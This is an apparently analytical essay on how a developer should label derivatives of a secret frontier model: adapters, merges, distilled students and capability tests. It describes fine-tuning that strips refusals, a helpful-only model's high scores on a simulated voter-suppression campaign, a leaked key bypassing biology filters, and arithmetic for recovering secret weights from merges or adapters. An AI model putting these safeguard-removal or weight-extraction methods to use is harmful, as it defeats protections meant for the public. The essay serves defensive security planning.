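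OpenAI looked for this effect before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open-weight model should include fine-tuning, because malicious users could fine-tune the model too. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. So fine-tuning by a well-equipped developer doesn't always take a model over a threshold, but a parent that starts just below one needs a much smaller gain to cross it.

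Training can also remove refusals. A helpful-only model is a version with little or none of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers use such versions to test what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports one of these tests, in which the model had to run a multi-week political influence campaign on simulated social media. The fully trained version refused to take part. The helpful-only version's median score was 29.5 out of 32 when the aim was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and 28.5 when it was to inflame social divisions.

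These scores don't clearly show how dangerous the model is. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model scored near the top of the scale and its targets were simulated people. The helpful-only version of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 23.5 and 26.0, which Anthropic considered well below what an autonomous campaign would need. Still, one version refused while another scored 29.5, which shows how much two versions of a model can differ in what they will do for a user.

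Whether a helpful-only copy of P needs a higher label than P depends on what an attacker can get hold of. Someone who steals P can train its refusals away, so stealing the helpful-only copy instead would save them only some work. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) cites several studies in which a few harmful examples, or even harmless data, undid a model's safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and points to thousands of open-weight models that people have fine-tuned for that purpose.

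The difference is much larger for someone who can send prompts to a model but can't change its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to the powerful Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology, though nobody took any weights. Those filters were separate from the weights, but a leaked key to a helpful-only model would carry a similar risk.

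P's developer could keep the helpful-only copy at Restricted and add a compartment for models without refusals, so that fewer people could use it. If two services differ only in safeguards outside the weights, the file doesn't need a separate label for each. Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users, have identical weights, so a single label can cover the file while each service has its own access rules.

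Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models. The Future of Life Institute reported that in late 2025 OpenAI and Google offered this for several models, and Anthropic offered it for one older, smaller model. Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning used such services. A customer could therefore weaken a model's refusals without holding the weights, so the developer should test each customer's version before relying on P's integrity label.

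Fine-tuning can make a model reveal more of its parent's training data. In one *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) experiment, fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 model recovered 43% of the targeted private data, and training only an adapter recovered 41%. For two larger models, adapters recovered more than full fine-tuning. These were small, old models, but the result is a good reason not to remove the mark for memorised data just because the new training data were public.

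### The arithmetic of an adapter

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a d₁ × d₂ matrix, then B is d₁ × r and A is r × d₂, where r, called the rank, is small. LoRA usually multiplies BA by a fixed number, which the developer can absorb into B. For this matrix, the adapter has r(d₁ + d₂) weights, compared with d₁d₂ in W.

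Suppose one of P's matrices has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, and the rank is 16.

| | Calculation | Weights | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix W | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268,435,456 | 537 MB |
| Adapter matrices B and A | 16 × (16,384 + 16,384) | 524,288 | 1 MB |

The adapter is 512 times smaller. If the same ratio held throughout P, the whole adapter would have about 2 billion weights and take up about 4 GB.

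That is still plenty of room for private text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorising them. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight. At that rate, P's adapter could hold 0.5 to 0.8 GB, or at least 49,000 transcripts of ten kilobytes each. The models in the experiment had at most 1.5 billion weights, so this is only a rough estimate for P.

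How much an adapter memorises in practice depends on how the developer trains it. Tan and colleagues hid random numbers in the answers to some training examples. When the adapter learned to imitate the answers, it stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. When it learned from rewards for its own answers, it stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so got no reward for one. P's developer could reduce the risk to customers by training the adapter with rewards. However, the experiment put secrets only in the answers, and real transcripts contain private details on both sides of the conversation.

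### What does an adapter reveal without its parent?

Without P, the adapter is a set of changes to unknown weights. It can't answer questions, so a thief can't simply ask it about customers. Anyone who opens it can still see the dimensions of the matrices it modifies, which reveals a little about P's design.

Statistical methods can extract more. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a program to read adapters for a 3-billion-weight Llama model without running the model. It predicted each adapter's score on a science test with an average error of about 0.3 percentage points. It was much worse at identifying what was in the training data. Given one adapter trained on text expressing a certain emotion and one trained without such text, the program would rank the first higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For image-model adapters trained on photographs of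 faces with certain features, the figure was 90%.

The program had learned from many other adapters for the same parent, each with known training data or test scores. An outsider without P couldn't make such a collection for P, but an employee could.

Other studies also found that adapters reveal more when someone can run them with the parent. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) identified the subject area of an adapter's training data more reliably from the text the adapter produced with its parent than from statistics about its weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model looked for adapters with a backdoor, meaning hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. It caught 41 of 48 from a comparison of outputs, but none from a one-page summary of the weights. A better summary might have helped, since this one omitted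 some information relevant to these adapters.

The private text is still in the file, and a thief needs only P to read it. If P leaks or the developer publishes it, every stolen copy of the adapter becomes readable. Something similar happened in 2023 with Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. Meta had licensed LLaMA only to researchers, and Vicuna's developers were not free to publish LLaMA's weights, so they first published only the difference between the two models' weights. The difference was useless alone, but anyone with LLaMA could add it to LLaMA's weights to get Vicuna. LLaMA had leaked online by then, so withholding its weights stopped few people from getting Vicuna. The adapter should therefore keep its Customer compartment even if P is secret.

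### When several derivatives reveal the parent

A developer often adds BA to W permanently, producing an ordinary model file, here called a fused model (W′). Anyone who gets both the fused model and the adapter can recover the parent by subtracting BA from W′, since W = W′ − BA.

Several fused models can be enough to recover the original weights, even without any of the adapters. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered the original weights of an image classifier and of the image generator Stable Diffusion almost exactly from five adapted versions of each. For Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-weight language model, they needed 8 or 12 versions, depending on the type of fine-tuning. With 8 versions, the typical squared error per weight was about 10⁻²², compared with about 10⁻¹¹ from simply averaging the versions.

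Horwitz and colleagues were worried about developers who publish only safety-trained versions of a model and assume that nobody can recover the earlier version. They showed that this can be done from LoRA versions of a single parent. They left open whether it can be done with full fine-tuning, which they thought was probably the hardest case. In 2024 they knew of no developer that had released several versions of a model with LoRA safety training.

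Two years later, *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) still treated this as the best method of recovering weights, and proposed a defence for models that run on phones and similar devices. The defence removes the most important part of each weight matrix from the stored model and supplies it through protected adapters. In tests on Stable Diffusion, the attack failed to recover the original weights even with many adapted versions. Ahn and colleagues describe this as practical resistance, without the mathematical guarantee that encryption gives. The lack of a guarantee is a weakness, because *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) reports an attack that accurately recovered most of the weights hidden by an earlier scheme, and the computation cost at most 22 US cents per model.

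P's developer faces the risk that reviewers will lower the labels of several merged models one at a time, each on the grounds that it isn't exactly P. Reviewers need a record of every related file already released, because files that are safe to release separately may not be safe together, as with an encrypted backup and its key.

### Averages and task vectors

Merging gives the simplest case of recovering a parent. Let M be the average of P and the published model Q, so that for every weight

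M = (P + Q) / 2.

Anyone who has M can rearrange this to recover P, which is why an escape hatch for the average would release P too:

P = 2M − Q.

Anyone who has Q can recover P from the average, M, except for what rounding removes. Suppose a weight is 0.71 in P and 0.66 in Q. The average is 0.685, which a file with two decimal places might store as 0.69. The formula then gives 2 × 0.69 − 0.66 = 0.72, which is off by 0.01, twice the original rounding error. If the developer stored M at 4 bits, doubling the error would leave a copy of P with roughly the precision of 3-bit rounding, which a very large model may tolerate well.

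The proof holds whether or not M works. If P and Q have separate training histories, their average will probably produce nonsense, as Song and Zheng's survey explains. A reviewer who tested M would then find no dangerous abilities and might lower its label, even though the file would still contain P.

A secret mixing ratio helps very little. If P's share of the mixture is a, then M = aP + (1 − a)Q, which is the same as

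M − Q = a(P − Q).

The thief can calculate the left side, which gives every difference between P and Q up to a single unknown scale factor, even if the model has a trillion weights. If the true share is 50% and the thief guesses 48%, the result overshoots P by about 4% of its difference from Q, and the thief can try other guesses until the model works well. Using a different ratio in each layer would make the search harder, but a hundred or so unknown ratios would still protect the model much less than encryption.

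A very small share does partly protect P, because recovering P multiplies the rounding errors by 1/a. If P's share were 1%, the errors would grow a hundredfold. In one common 16-bit format, they could then be as large as a fifth of a typical weight, leaving the thief with only a coarse copy of P. But the developer would also get little benefit from adding so little of P.

A merge hides P better when the other model is also secret. If M is the average of P and a secret model R, each weight gives one equation with two unknowns, so P can't be recovered from M alone. M might still have the abilities of both models, so it would stay Restricted. Releasing a second mixture of P and R in different proportions would remove the protection. If M₁ is half P and half R, and M₂ is one quarter P and three quarters R, then P = 3M₁ − 2M₂.

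Developers can also merge the changes that fine-tuning made. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus its parent's, or τ = W′ − W. Adding several task vectors to the parent can combine their skills in one model:

M = W + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each change. With both at one half, M is the average of the two fine-tuned models. BA is a compact task vector, and the file that Vicuna's makers published was a full-sized one.

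Anyone who knows the strengths can use the same subtraction to recover a secret task vector from M if the parent and the other task vectors are public, or to recover a secret parent if all the task vectors are public. The task vector made by subtracting the refusing version of P from the helpful-only version does nothing by itself, but adding it to P gives the helpful-only model exactly. It should therefore go in the same compartment as that model.

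### How much training makes a new model?

If the developer trains a copy of P for long enough, people will reasonably call the result a new model. Under the join rule, every later version still inherits P's label, because its training started from P's weights. Regulators have set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in the further training, but these determine who has legal duties for a model and don't measure what its weights would reveal.

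A better guide for the label is how much P still contributes. If training P took 100 units of computation and the developer adds 5, nearly all the computation behind the result came from P. If the developer adds 300, starting from P saved at most a quarter of the total. A stricter check would be to give a public model the same further training and see whether it ends up equally capable. This would be extremely expensive for a model of P's size, so the developer would probably have to try it on smaller models.

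Even a convincing answer would justify removing only the mark for exact weights. Further training usually adds abilities, so the new model needs its own assessment and could easily need a higher label than P. It also normally keeps P's arrangement of layers and may keep text that P memorised. A developer who decides that a derivative is a new model therefore has a reason to label it from scratch, but not to assume that the label will be lower.

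### Labels for P's adapter and for its average with Q

| What the label protects | Support adapter, stored without P | Average of P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Remove the mark | Keep it, even if the average works badly |
| Exact weights | Remove the mark | Keep it, because subtracting Q recovers P |
| Memorised data | Keep the Customer compartment | Keep P's mark |
| Design know-how | Remove the mark if the sizes of P's layers aren't secret | Keep it |
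| Safeguards (integrity) | Retest P with the adapter loaded | Use the lower of P's and Q's labels until retested |

The join rule made the adapter Restricted with Customer. A trusted reviewer could lower this to Internal with Customer, the label of the transcripts the adapter learned from, because the adapter has none of P's abilities without P and can't be used to rebuild P. Support staff could then store and manage the adapter without clearance for P's weights. An adapter that removed refusals or taught a dangerous skill would not qualify for the lower label, since it would be valuable to anyone who already had P.

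The lower label applies only to the separate adapter file, and a fused model would still be Restricted with Customer. Anyone cleared only for the adapter must also not receive the fused model at a lower label, because they could subtract the adapter from it and recover the base model.

The average of P and Q should stay Restricted. The case for keeping the label to protect exact weights would be weaker only if the merge used a much smaller share of P or included a second secret ingredient. Even then, the developer would have to show that the merged model lacked P's dangerous abilities.

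## Does a distilled model carry its teacher's secrets?

Anyone who has Q can subtract it from the average and recover P. They can't recover P this way from the small distilled model, which has its own weights and learned only from P's answers. Its label depends on what can pass from teacher to student through those answers.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model writes one token at a time, each time giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking a token. A student model can learn from all the teacher's probabilities or only from the tokens the teacher picked.

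With the whole list, the developer trains the student to minimise

L_prob = −Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v | earlier text) · log p_S(v | earlier text),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v at position t. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. With only the text, the developer minimises

L_text = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | earlier text),

where yₜ is the token that the teacher wrote. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, use this second loss, with extra weight on the examples that help the student most.

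Suppose the text so far is "take the tablets with". The teacher gives "food" 70%, "water" 20% and "milk" 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The first loss is 0.89, and the lowest it could be is 0.80, so training slightly corrects the student's probabilities for all three words. If the student sees only that the teacher wrote "food", the second loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and training makes "food" more likely. The student would need many similar sentences to learn that the teacher also gave "milk" some probability. If the teacher picks words according to its own probabilities, the second loss equals the first on average, so the student can learn the same probabilities from text, but more slowly.

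Neither formula contains the teacher's weights. The training program compares outputs and adjusts the student's weights. The student can have far fewer weights than the teacher and a different arrangement of layers. However, some developers start the student from a cut-down copy of the teacher, so that student contains some of the teacher's weights. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, a developer working in-house can also train a student to match the teacher's internal activations. The rest of this section assumes that P's student started as a small public model and learned from a billion tokens of P's answers.

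### A billion tokens fit in two gigabytes

Each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) carries at most 17 bits, so a billion tokens of P's answers carry at most 17 billion bits, or about 2.1 GB. P's file is 2 TB, which means the answers contain at most about 0.1% as much information as P. The true figure is much lower, because ordinary text is easy to predict and only random text reaches 17 bits per token.

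Nobody could rebuild P's 2 TB file from 2.1 GB of text, so a reviewer can reasonably conclude that the student has at most 0.1% of the information in P's exact weights. That limit does not apply to P's abilities. Any one skill probably takes up little of P's file, and the student already has much of what the skill requires, such as grammar, arithmetic and some programming. A billion tokens is also a lot of teaching material, roughly as long as 5,000 thick textbooks.

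Much less text can be enough. GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, has about 7,500 training problems. Worked solutions to all of them, at 300 tokens each, would take up less than 5 MB, and training a small model on solutions like these can make it many times better at such problems.

### How much ability passes through text?

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) measured this effect by training three small students on a teacher's full worked solutions or on its final answers alone, then testing them on GSM8K.

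| Student | Weights | Score after final answers only | Score after full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 4.2% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 5.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.1% | 74.9% |

On MATH, a harder set of problems, the Qwen student scored 10.4% when trained on final answers and 44.2% when trained on full solutions, so it learned much more from the working than from the answers. The choice of student also matters a great deal, since students of the same teacher scored from 30% to 75%.

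Allouah and colleagues found a similar jump with commercial frontier models as teachers. A 3-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.76% on GSM8K before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on the frontier models' reasoning. The initial score below 1% suggests that the model wasn't working through the problems at all, so some of the gain may be ability it already had. This makes little difference to how the model should be labelled, because a thief would get the improved model either way.

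OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) compares the hacking skills of two student models trained on a teacher's output. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI's reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and customers see only a summary of it. OpenAI trained one student on the summaries and the other, from the same starting point, on the full reasoning. It then gave both a little reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) gives the scores when each student could use up to about 520,000 tokens.

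| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The student trained on full reasoning scored higher on both tests, although that reasoning came from defensive tasks. The result was less clear when the students had less room to think. At about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the student trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%. OpenAI concluded that protecting the teacher's reasoning reduces how much ability passes to a student. It has a commercial reason to want that conclusion, and it tested only one kind of student. The experiment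 also measures only what full reasoning adds to summaries, and the student trained on summaries still learned to exploit some flaws.

### Can a rival catch up by collecting text?

The best-known cases of distillation involve Chinese companies and American models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three of these companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies that it said had taken billions of tokens from American models, and called distillation the core of their strategy.

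The advisory is better evidence that the companies collected text than that the text was decisive, because it doesn't compare models trained with and without that text. Its dates are also unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by the middle of 2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out later, and R1 was already out in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used newer models for later versions of V3, but the advisory doesn't say so.

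Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together took 150 to 400 billion tokens. At 17 bits per token, that would be up to 850 GB, or more than 40% of the size of P's file. Yet Lambert thought the text could meaningfully improve the companies' models without being crucial, and he considered DeepSeek's share negligible. Counting bits can therefore overstate what a student gets as well as understate it. He also says that text from a strong teacher sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons that researchers find hard to predict.

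Lambert's main doubt concerns reinforcement learning, which now produces many of the best models' abilities. A model has to practise on its own attempts, so a teacher's text can't replace that stage. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra makes the same argument more strongly in the essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Millidge thinks that a teacher's text mostly provides a "cold start", enough initial skill for a model to earn its first rewards. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, which showed that even the cold start is optional, though the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. Zyphra trains on text from other companies' models, so Millidge has experience of the method and an interest in defending it.

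OpenAI's scores partly support both sides. Reinforcement learning raised the summary-trained student from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, a much larger gain than came from using full reasoning instead of summaries. But the student trained on full reasoning stayed ahead after reinforcement learning, and its lead on ExploitBench grew from 6.4 points to 9.8. The initial training therefore still mattered, at least after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

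Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This may provide a better test of how much the Chinese companies depend on text from American models. Their next models should fall behind if that text is central to their work, but keep up if it mostly saves them time at the start.

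The doubters' argument is a reason for P's developer to be careful. If reinforcement learning can add 29 points to a student's score after distillation, the score at the end of distillation understates how capable a thief could make the student.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also learn things that its training text doesn't mention. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They deleted anything that wasn't a number in the right format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. In another experiment, a student fine-tuned only on numbers picked up some of the harmful behaviour its teacher had learned.

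The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let both models begin with weights θ₀, and let the teacher's extra training move its weights by a small amount Δ_T. On some input, let J be the matrix that states how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

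Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T,

where η is the size of the step. Comparing the two directions gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, and usually moves slightly towards it. If the two models start with different weights, each has its own J, and the product can be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. Their result covers only small steps, so it explains why the effect is possible but not how strong it will be.

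In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that subliminal learning depends on a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually did too. The developer could easily make such changes, but it wouldn't know in advance which hidden trait to look for.

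In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) of the company CTGT tested a more practical case, in which the teacher and student had different base models. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids subjects such as Tiananmen, to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They then asked pairs of questions, one about China and one about a similar event elsewhere, and had four other AI models rate each answer's censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 political pairs, the teacher's answers about China scored 45 points higher than its other answers. The gap for gpt-oss was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 after, so the censorship had not transferred.

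This doesn't contradict the owl experiment, because the two models had different starting weights. The training text was also about finance, so it would have contained few examples of censorship to imitate. The study doesn't show much about the transfer of skill either, because a copy of gpt-oss trained on its own corrected work did as well at finance as the copy with a Chinese teacher. Yu and colleagues work for a company that promotes its own finance models, though they published their questions and the models for others to check.

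P's student was built from a public model with a different starting point from P's, so hidden traits are unlikely to reach it. The risk is greater when one copy of P teaches another. If the developer used the helpful-only version of P to write harmless training text for the ordinary version, some of the ordinary version's refusals might weaken. The same risk applies to a student made by removing parts of P.

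### If the answers are public, why is the student secret?

P's developer already releases P's answers to customers as Public text. A customer could train a student on many of these answers, and that student would be Public under the join rule because everything that went into it was Public. It seems inconsistent to label the developer's own student Restricted if it learned from the same answers.

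Information theory supports this argument. Write I(A; B) for the information that A and B have in common. If a student S depends on P only through a set of answers Y, then

I(P; S) ≤ I(P; Y).

Anything someone could learn about P by studying the student, they could in principle have learned from the teacher's answers, because training can't create information about P that the answers lacked. The same reasoning lets a differential privacy guarantee cover a model's derivatives.

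Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by the technology analyst Ben Thompson to bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Thompson argues that distillation is nearly impossible to stop because it consists of asking a model questions. If he is right, outsiders could distill the teacher themselves, and labeling the developer's own student model secret would mainly inconvenience the developer's staff.

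The argument is right about information, but it doesn't fully account for the danger. A capability label is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, whether or not that ability reveals anything about P. A customer who asks P for help with an attack may get a refusal, and the company can close the account. But someone who has the student's weights can ask it anything, as often as they like, and train it further. The company accepted the risk of selling answers partly because it could monitor how people used them.

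### What customers don't get

The argument also assumes that the student learned only from what the company sells. One difference between the student's training data and what a customer can buy is volume. A company can permit the release of each answer without permitting the release of a billion tokens of them, just as a list of unclassified facts can be classified as a whole. If it limits how much each customer can collect, it has not made the whole collection public. This objection is fairly weak for P's student, because customers can already collect that much. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Interconnects assumes, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges came to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, more than P's student needed. Volume is a better reason to restrict a student that learned from a trillion tokens.

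Hidden reasoning is a much bigger gap. A company that shows customers only summaries has never released the full reasoning, so a student trained on that reasoning has learned from Restricted text. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) that this reasoning can reveal information that the final answer leaves out. Outsiders sometimes get hold of it. In OpenAI's tests, simulated attacks to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). But a leak doesn't lower a label by itself, as the government's treatment of the WikiLeaks documents shows.

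Hiding the reasoning also gives only limited protection. Allouah and colleagues found that students learned useful skills even from the summaries that commercial models show. They also tested defences that alter a teacher's text to make it less useful for training. Students that concentrated on the most helpful examples scored about 50% higher than those that treated all examples alike. These defences can make training less effective, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that altered text is harmless.

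A developer also has its model's output probabilities, which its customers usually lack. Interconnects notes that distillation in the original, technical sense is impossible through the major companies' services, because they don't expose the information it requires. Suppose the developer saves the 256 most likely tokens at each position, as Panferov and colleagues did for Apertus. Identifying each token takes 17 bits and storing its probability takes perhaps 16, so each position takes 256 × 33 = 8,448 bits, about 500 times as many as a single token without its probability.

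Detailed probabilities can reveal some of the exact weights. A model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into one score per token. If P's internal list has 16,384 numbers, its lists of 131,072 scores can vary in only 16,384 independent ways. Someone with enough complete lists of scores can work out the length of the internal list and much of the last layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. The method needs precise scores, which a student only imitates, so there is more reason to put the mark for exact weights on the saved probabilities than on the student.

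Finally, the teacher may be a model that no customer can use. Anthropic says that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Interconnects says that some keep internal models just to write training text. A company that keeps its teacher internal hasn't released any of the teacher's answers, so the consistency argument doesn't apply. Nor does it apply to the helpful-only version of P, whose answers include ones that the public version would refuse to give.

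### Gemma as an official release

Since 2024, Google has published models distilled from teachers whose weights it keeps secret. Anyone may download the weights of its Gemma models, while those of its main Gemini models stay secret. Google's *Gemma 2* report (2024) says that the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights learned from a larger model's probabilities. In a trial, distilling a 7-billion-weight teacher into a 2-billion-weight student raised the student's average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google distilled every model in the next generation, using 256 of the teacher's scores at each position.

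In label terms, Google declassified the Gemma models. The join rule would give each one its teacher's label, but Google, acting as a trusted downgrader, released them anyway. It couldn't have relied on the consistency argument, because it trained the students over trillions of tokens on detailed probabilities that it didn't sell to customers. Its reports instead describe tests of the students, including how often they repeated training text and, for Gemma 3, how much they knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

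Meta did something similar in 2025 when it published two Llama 4 models distilled from Behemoth, an unreleased model with about two trillion weights. These cases show that large companies are willing to publish a student while keeping its teacher private. They are weaker evidence that every student is safe to publish, because the companies chose which ones to release and the largest Gemma 3 model had only 27 billion weights. Publishing a model is also permanent, since nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

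### The label for P's distilled model

The student model distilled from P should stay Restricted for now, but only because of what it might be able to do. The developer can remove the mark for exact weights at once, because the student has none of P's weights and nobody could rebuild P from it. The developer can also remove the mark for design know-how if the student has a published architecture and learned only from P's final answers. A student that learned from P's hidden reasoning should keep the know-how mark, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that this reasoning can show outsiders how a model structures its problem-solving.

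Memorised data is easier to deal with here than in P's other derivatives. A reviewer can search the billion tokens of answers for private passages and delete them before training starts, but can't redact P's weights. Since the student began as a public model, P's private text can reach it almost only through the answers. If the search finds nothing, or the developer retrains the student after deleting what it found, the mark can be removed. But a search for exact passages would miss paraphrases, so the developer should be stricter with a few very sensitive documents than with ordinary ones.

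The developer still has to test the student's capabilities directly, because the GSM8K scores, which range from 30% to 75%, show that nobody can predict them from the teacher and training text alone. If the student is clearly below the level that made P Restricted, even after further training, a reviewer could lower the student's label to Internal or Public.

The student also needs its own integrity label. P's answers to ordinary public questions give the student few refusals to imitate, and CTGT's result suggests that behaviour missing from the training text may not transfer to a different base model. The developer should assume the student lacks P's safeguards until somebody has tested the student for them.

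The developer should keep the file of saved answers at Restricted even if it lowers the student's label or publishes the student. A larger or better student could learn more from the same text, and the file may include P's hidden reasoning or probabilities, which no customer has seen.

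## Can testing show that a derivative deserves a lower label?

The join rule sets a model's label by what went into it. The developer could instead test what the model can do and set the label by that. This could correct labels that are too high or too low. A small research model that is Restricted only because a colleague used P to choose its training text could get a lower label if testers found nothing dangerous in it. If testers found a hazardous skill in a model trained entirely on public papers, that model could get a high label, which the join rule would never give it.

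But testing can settle only the concern about capabilities, which is one of several behind P's label. The average of P and Q might fail every capability test, yet anyone who has Q could still use the average to recover P. The developer would therefore do best to start each derivative at its inherited label and treat test results as grounds for removing only the capabilities mark.

### From a score to a label

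A test that can lower a label has four parts, and the developer should settle them before anyone sees a score.

1. The threshold, T, is the level of a dangerous skill at which a model becomes Restricted.
2. Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything the model can do. Testers train away its refusals, fine-tune it on the skill, give it tools and let it try repeatedly. They record the best score they can get, s.
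3. The safety margin has two components. One, e, allows for luck in the choice of questions. The other, g, allows for ability that the testers failed to bring out but an attacker might.
4. The decision is to lower the label only if s + e + g < T.

Suppose T is 50, the test has 300 questions and the developer sets g at 10 points. If P's distilled student scores 30, e is about 5.2, so the total is 45.2 and the student passes. If it scores 40, e is about 5.5, so the total is 55.5 and the student stays Restricted. Using 1,200 questions would halve e, but the total would be 52.8, which is still above T. More questions would not reduce g, which depends on how good the testers are.

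The developer can roughly estimate g by checking how much of a hidden skill its testers can recover. It could train a model that scores 80 to hide the skill, then give it to a team that doesn't know the original score. If the team gets the score back up to only 72, g should be at least 8.

People can also game the procedure. If the test wrongly passes 2.5% of models exactly at the threshold, a team that submits 20 such checkpoints has about a 40% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. The developer should count failed attempts against later ones. It should also keep the test questions from the team that wants the lower label, for the same reason that robust declassification keeps attackers from influencing a release.

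### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI went through most of these steps before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They then took that attacker's role and trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

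The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, with little or no loss of general ability. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on expert material, including laboratory procedures with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

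One biology test shows why elicitation matters. It asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

| Compared with | Fine-tuned model on biology | Fine-tuned model on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on four outside tests | Level or worse throughout |
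| Other open-weight models | Level with the best or better | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at finding faults in laboratory procedures | No measured baseline |

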